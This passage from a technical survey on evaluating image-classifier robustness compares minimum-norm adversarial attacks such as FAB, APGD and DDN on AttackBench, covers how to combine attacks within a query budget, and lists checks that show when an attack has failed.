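Suppose a network has an accuracy of 0.9, the frontier ends at 2, and the areas are 0.85 for the attack and 0.80 for the frontier. The index is $(1.8-0.85)/(1.8-0.80) = 0.95$. (Cinà and colleagues print the robust accuracy at $\varepsilon_0$ in place of $\rho_0$. That value is zero by definition, and the index would come out at 1.06, above its supposed maximum of 1. Scionis and colleagues print the correct form.)

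The area under a robust accuracy curve equals the average perturbation length, if we count misclassified pictures as zero and cap perturbations at $\varepsilon_0$. In the five-picture example with distances of 0.02, 0.05, 0.11, 0.19 and 0.32, both the area and the average are 0.138. The index of 0.95 calculated above therefore means that the attack's perturbations are on average about 6% longer than the frontier's.

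The same 6% can produce a different index, because the end of the frontier depends on the single most robust picture. If one unusual picture moved that end from 2 to 4 and the areas hardly changed, the index would rise to $(3.6-0.85)/(3.6-0.80) = 0.98$. Average lengths are easier to interpret when an evaluator wants to know how far an attack is from the frontier on one network.

A high index also doesn't prove that an attack is close to the true minimum. In the two-unit example, DeepFool, DDN, FMN and SuperDeepFool all end at or near a distance of 3 when they start from the original input. If the pool contained only these attacks, the frontier would be about 3 and all four would look nearly optimal on this input, although a perturbation of 1.698 exists. The frontier is more reliable when the pool includes attacks that start in different places or use different kinds of search.

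### FAB's place in AttackBench

FAB wasn't among the five best attacks for any norm on either dataset. The next table compares the version of FAB in Adversarial Library, an attack collection, with the best implementation of every other attack. It gives FAB's average index on the five CIFAR-10 networks, calculated from the individual scores that Cinà and colleagues published.

| Norm | Best attack | FAB, five networks | FAB's place | FAB without the obfuscating network | FAB's place |
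|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l_1$ | PDPGD, 93.2% | 67% | 7th of 11 | 84% | 4th, level with ALMA |
| $l_2$ | DDN, 92.9% | 75.4% | 12th of 15 | 94.0% | 2nd |
| $l_\infty$ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | 78.3% | 8th of 12 | 97.8% | 3rd |

FAB's poor ranking is mostly due to one network, which uses the discontinuous defence by Xiao and colleagues. FAB had already failed on this defence in Croce and Hein's tests. In AttackBench, FAB found $l_\infty$ adversarial examples for 99.9% of the pictures on this network, but the perturbations were so large that its index was only 0.6%. On the other four networks, FAB was close to the best attacks in $l_2$ and $l_\infty$.

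FAB achieved this with relatively few iterations. On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the allowance covered about 180 iterations of FAB and 1,000 of DDN, because each FAB iteration needs nine backward passes. The original FAB code had the same rankings over all five networks but did slightly worse without the obfuscating network, coming sixth in $l_1$, fifth in $l_2$ and fourth in $l_\infty$.

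The version in torchattacks was much less reliable. In $l_1$, it broke only 5% of the pictures on the ordinarily trained network, about the share the network gets wrong without an attack. Its index should be close to zero by the formula, but Cinà and colleagues list 61%. Other attacks with very low success rates also have scores that don't match the formula, so their exact places in the ranking are uncertain.

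FAB isn't the only attack whose result depends on the implementation:

- In $l_1$ on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library about 26%. ART used five random starts by default instead of one, which consumed the allowance before the attack could test smaller sizes.
- In $l_2$ on ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2% and the Adversarial Library version 95.9%. The original used the cross-entropy loss and the library used DLR.
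- The Brendel-Bethge attack in the Foolbox library broke only 5.4% of the pictures in $l_2$ on the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. It made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it apparently never got beyond looking for a starting point.

A low rank in AttackBench therefore reflects the default settings as much as the method. Brendel and colleagues had tuned the same attack for each picture and obtained some of the shortest perturbations of their time.

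### Combining attacks within a query budget

No attack in AttackBench reached an index of 100%, so different attacks must have found the shortest perturbations on different pictures. Scionis and colleagues built on this in July 2026 by forming a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks: PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero (an $l_0$ attack) and a new version of APGD. They didn't include FAB, the Brendel-Bethge attack or SuperDeepFool, and gave no reason for leaving out FAB.

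The new version, APGD$_{\min}$, turns APGD into a minimum-norm attack, so one run covers every perturbation size. It estimates the distance to the boundary from the first gradient and uses that as its initial radius. The radius shrinks towards the best perturbation after a success and grows after a failure, and the step size changes in proportion. At its checkpoints, the attack can halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example.

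Scionis and colleagues used 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each. They chose the combinations of attacks on 17 networks and tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 queries per picture, the number of test networks on which the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack was as follows:

| Norm | Optimality index over all sizes | Robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual size | Average advantage at that size |
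|---|---|---|---|
| $l_1$ | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| $l_2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| $l_\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The comparison by index favours the new combinations, partly because they consist of attacks from the pool that defines the frontier, while AutoAttack isn't in that pool. Scionis and colleagues also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between its values at ten perturbation sizes. Where the true curve is below these lines, the reconstruction lowers AutoAttack's index. The differences were small in $l_\infty$, where AutoAttack's average index was 99.2% and the combination's was 99.6%.

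The results at a fixed size don't have these problems. They support using the new combinations in $l_2$ and, less strongly, in $l_1$, but not replacing AutoAttack for a single $l_\infty$ limit. AutoAttack also usually needed fewer queries, since it stops working on a picture once the network misclassifies it. It averaged between 192 and 7,006 queries per picture on the test networks, depending on the network and norm.

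The attack that performs best alone isn't necessarily the most useful in a combination. DDN came first in AttackBench for $l_2$, but the $l_2$ combination doesn't include it. That combination divides its queries among ALMA, PDGD and APGD$_{\min}$, with many runs aimed at particular classes. The $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ combinations use more than 70% of their queries for random restarts.

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when comparing two networks. If 4,000 queries already push a new network's curve below the curve that 12,000 queries gave for an established one, the evaluator can reject the new network, because more queries can only lower its curve. But the established network's curve is also only an upper bound, so a stronger attack might lower it further and reverse the order, as LRA did for two of the MNIST networks in 2019.

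### Choosing an attack

The choice depends on the network, the norm and whether the evaluator needs one size limit or the whole curve. The following starting points are based on the results so far:

| Network or question | First choice | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network with up to about a hundred units | Mixed-integer programming or GeoCert | None if the computation finishes |
| ReLU network with large linear regions | Single-region test | GeoCert for the remaining pictures |
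| Whole curve, $l_1$ | PDPGD or APGD for $l_1$ | FMN, FAB |
| Whole curve, $l_2$ | DDN or FAB | ALMA, PDGD and APGD$_{\min}$ |
| Whole curve, $l_\infty$ | APGD$_{\min}$, or APGD with a search over sizes | FAB, FMN |
| One size limit, many networks to compare | AutoAttack | MALT's choice of target classes on ImageNet |
| ReLU network trained for $l_\infty$, tested in $l_2$ or $l_1$ | FAB with 100 starts | An attack that starts from misclassified pictures; LRA on a sample in $l_2$ |
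| Discontinuous activations | Square Attack | APGD; an attack designed for the defence |

If fewer than 100 gradient computations per picture are available, SuperDeepFool is a good first choice in $l_2$, since it needed only 25 to 52 to come close to much slower attacks. 1,000 to 2,000 queries are enough for a single run of one of the attacks in the table. From about 4,000 queries, combining different attacks is usually better than running one of them for longer.

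Before the main run, an evaluator should try the chosen implementation on a network whose minimal perturbations are known. Croce and colleagues proposed using their exact solutions for this purpose. A network small enough for a mixed-integer solver to finish is a harder test, because its units may switch on or off between the image and the decision boundary. The evaluator should also check the default loss, the number of starts, and whether the code returns the best perturbation it found or the last one.

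### How many restarts are enough

Restarts helped FAB by very different amounts on two MNIST networks, so no fixed number works for every network. A practical approach is to compare one run with ten, and ten with 100, on a sample of a few hundred pictures. If going from ten to 100 still changes the results for more than a few pictures, the attack needs more runs or a different way of starting.

Even a long series of restarts without improvement is only limited evidence that a perturbation is minimal. If 3% of random starting points lead to a shorter perturbation, 100 restarts will miss all of those points about 5% of the time. When many pixels are irrelevant, the share of such points can be far smaller than 3%.

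Starting from misclassified images of several classes, or targeting a different class in each run, is then more useful than adding random restarts.

### Signs that an attack has failed

If restarts improve a result a lot, it may still be above the minimum, even if it looks strong. Most runs stop far from the best known solution, and a better one may be just as hard to find. Different results from different attacks are a similar warning, as with the Carlini-Wagner attack and LRA on Mądry's MNIST network. The evaluator should look at individual pictures as well as averages, because two attacks with the same average can each be far from the minimum on different pictures.

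An attack without a size limit should succeed on every picture, because it could replace the picture with one from another class. Any failure therefore means that the search went wrong. But a 100% success rate doesn't mean that the perturbations are close to the minimum, as FAB's result on the obfuscating network shows. For a simple comparison, the evaluator can run a binary search between each picture and the nearest picture that the network assigns to another class. If an attack often returns longer perturbations than this search, its gradients are probably giving it little useful direction.

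Robust accuracy should also keep falling as the limit on perturbation size grows. On the $l_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD's $l_2$ curve was nearly flat while robust accuracy under FAB kept falling, a sign that PGD was failing.

An average over successes can hide failures. Suppose an attack finds the first four distances in the five-picture example but fails on the fifth picture, which needs a perturbation of 0.32. Its successes average 0.093, while an attack that also breaks the fifth picture averages 0.138, so the weaker attack appears better. In 2018, Croce and Hein likewise left the Carlini-Wagner attack's failures out of one of their averages. If we count each failure as an infinite distance and report the median, both attacks in the example score 0.11. The full robust accuracy curve then shows that one of them never broke the fifth picture.

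An evaluator can also use a fixed-budget attack to check the result of a minimum-norm attack. If the minimum-norm attack returns a perturbation of length $d$, the evaluator can run targeted APGD on the same picture with a limit of $0.9d$. If APGD succeeds, the first perturbation was at least 11% longer than the minimum. If this happens on many pictures, the minimum-norm results aren't reliable enough to report. A failure doesn't prove that $d$ is close to the minimum.

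Lower bounds also help catch programming errors. No valid perturbation can be shorter than the certified radius from the picture's linear region. If an attack returns a shorter one, either the attack or the certificate contains a mistake, and the evaluator can find out which by running the unmodified network on the perturbed picture.
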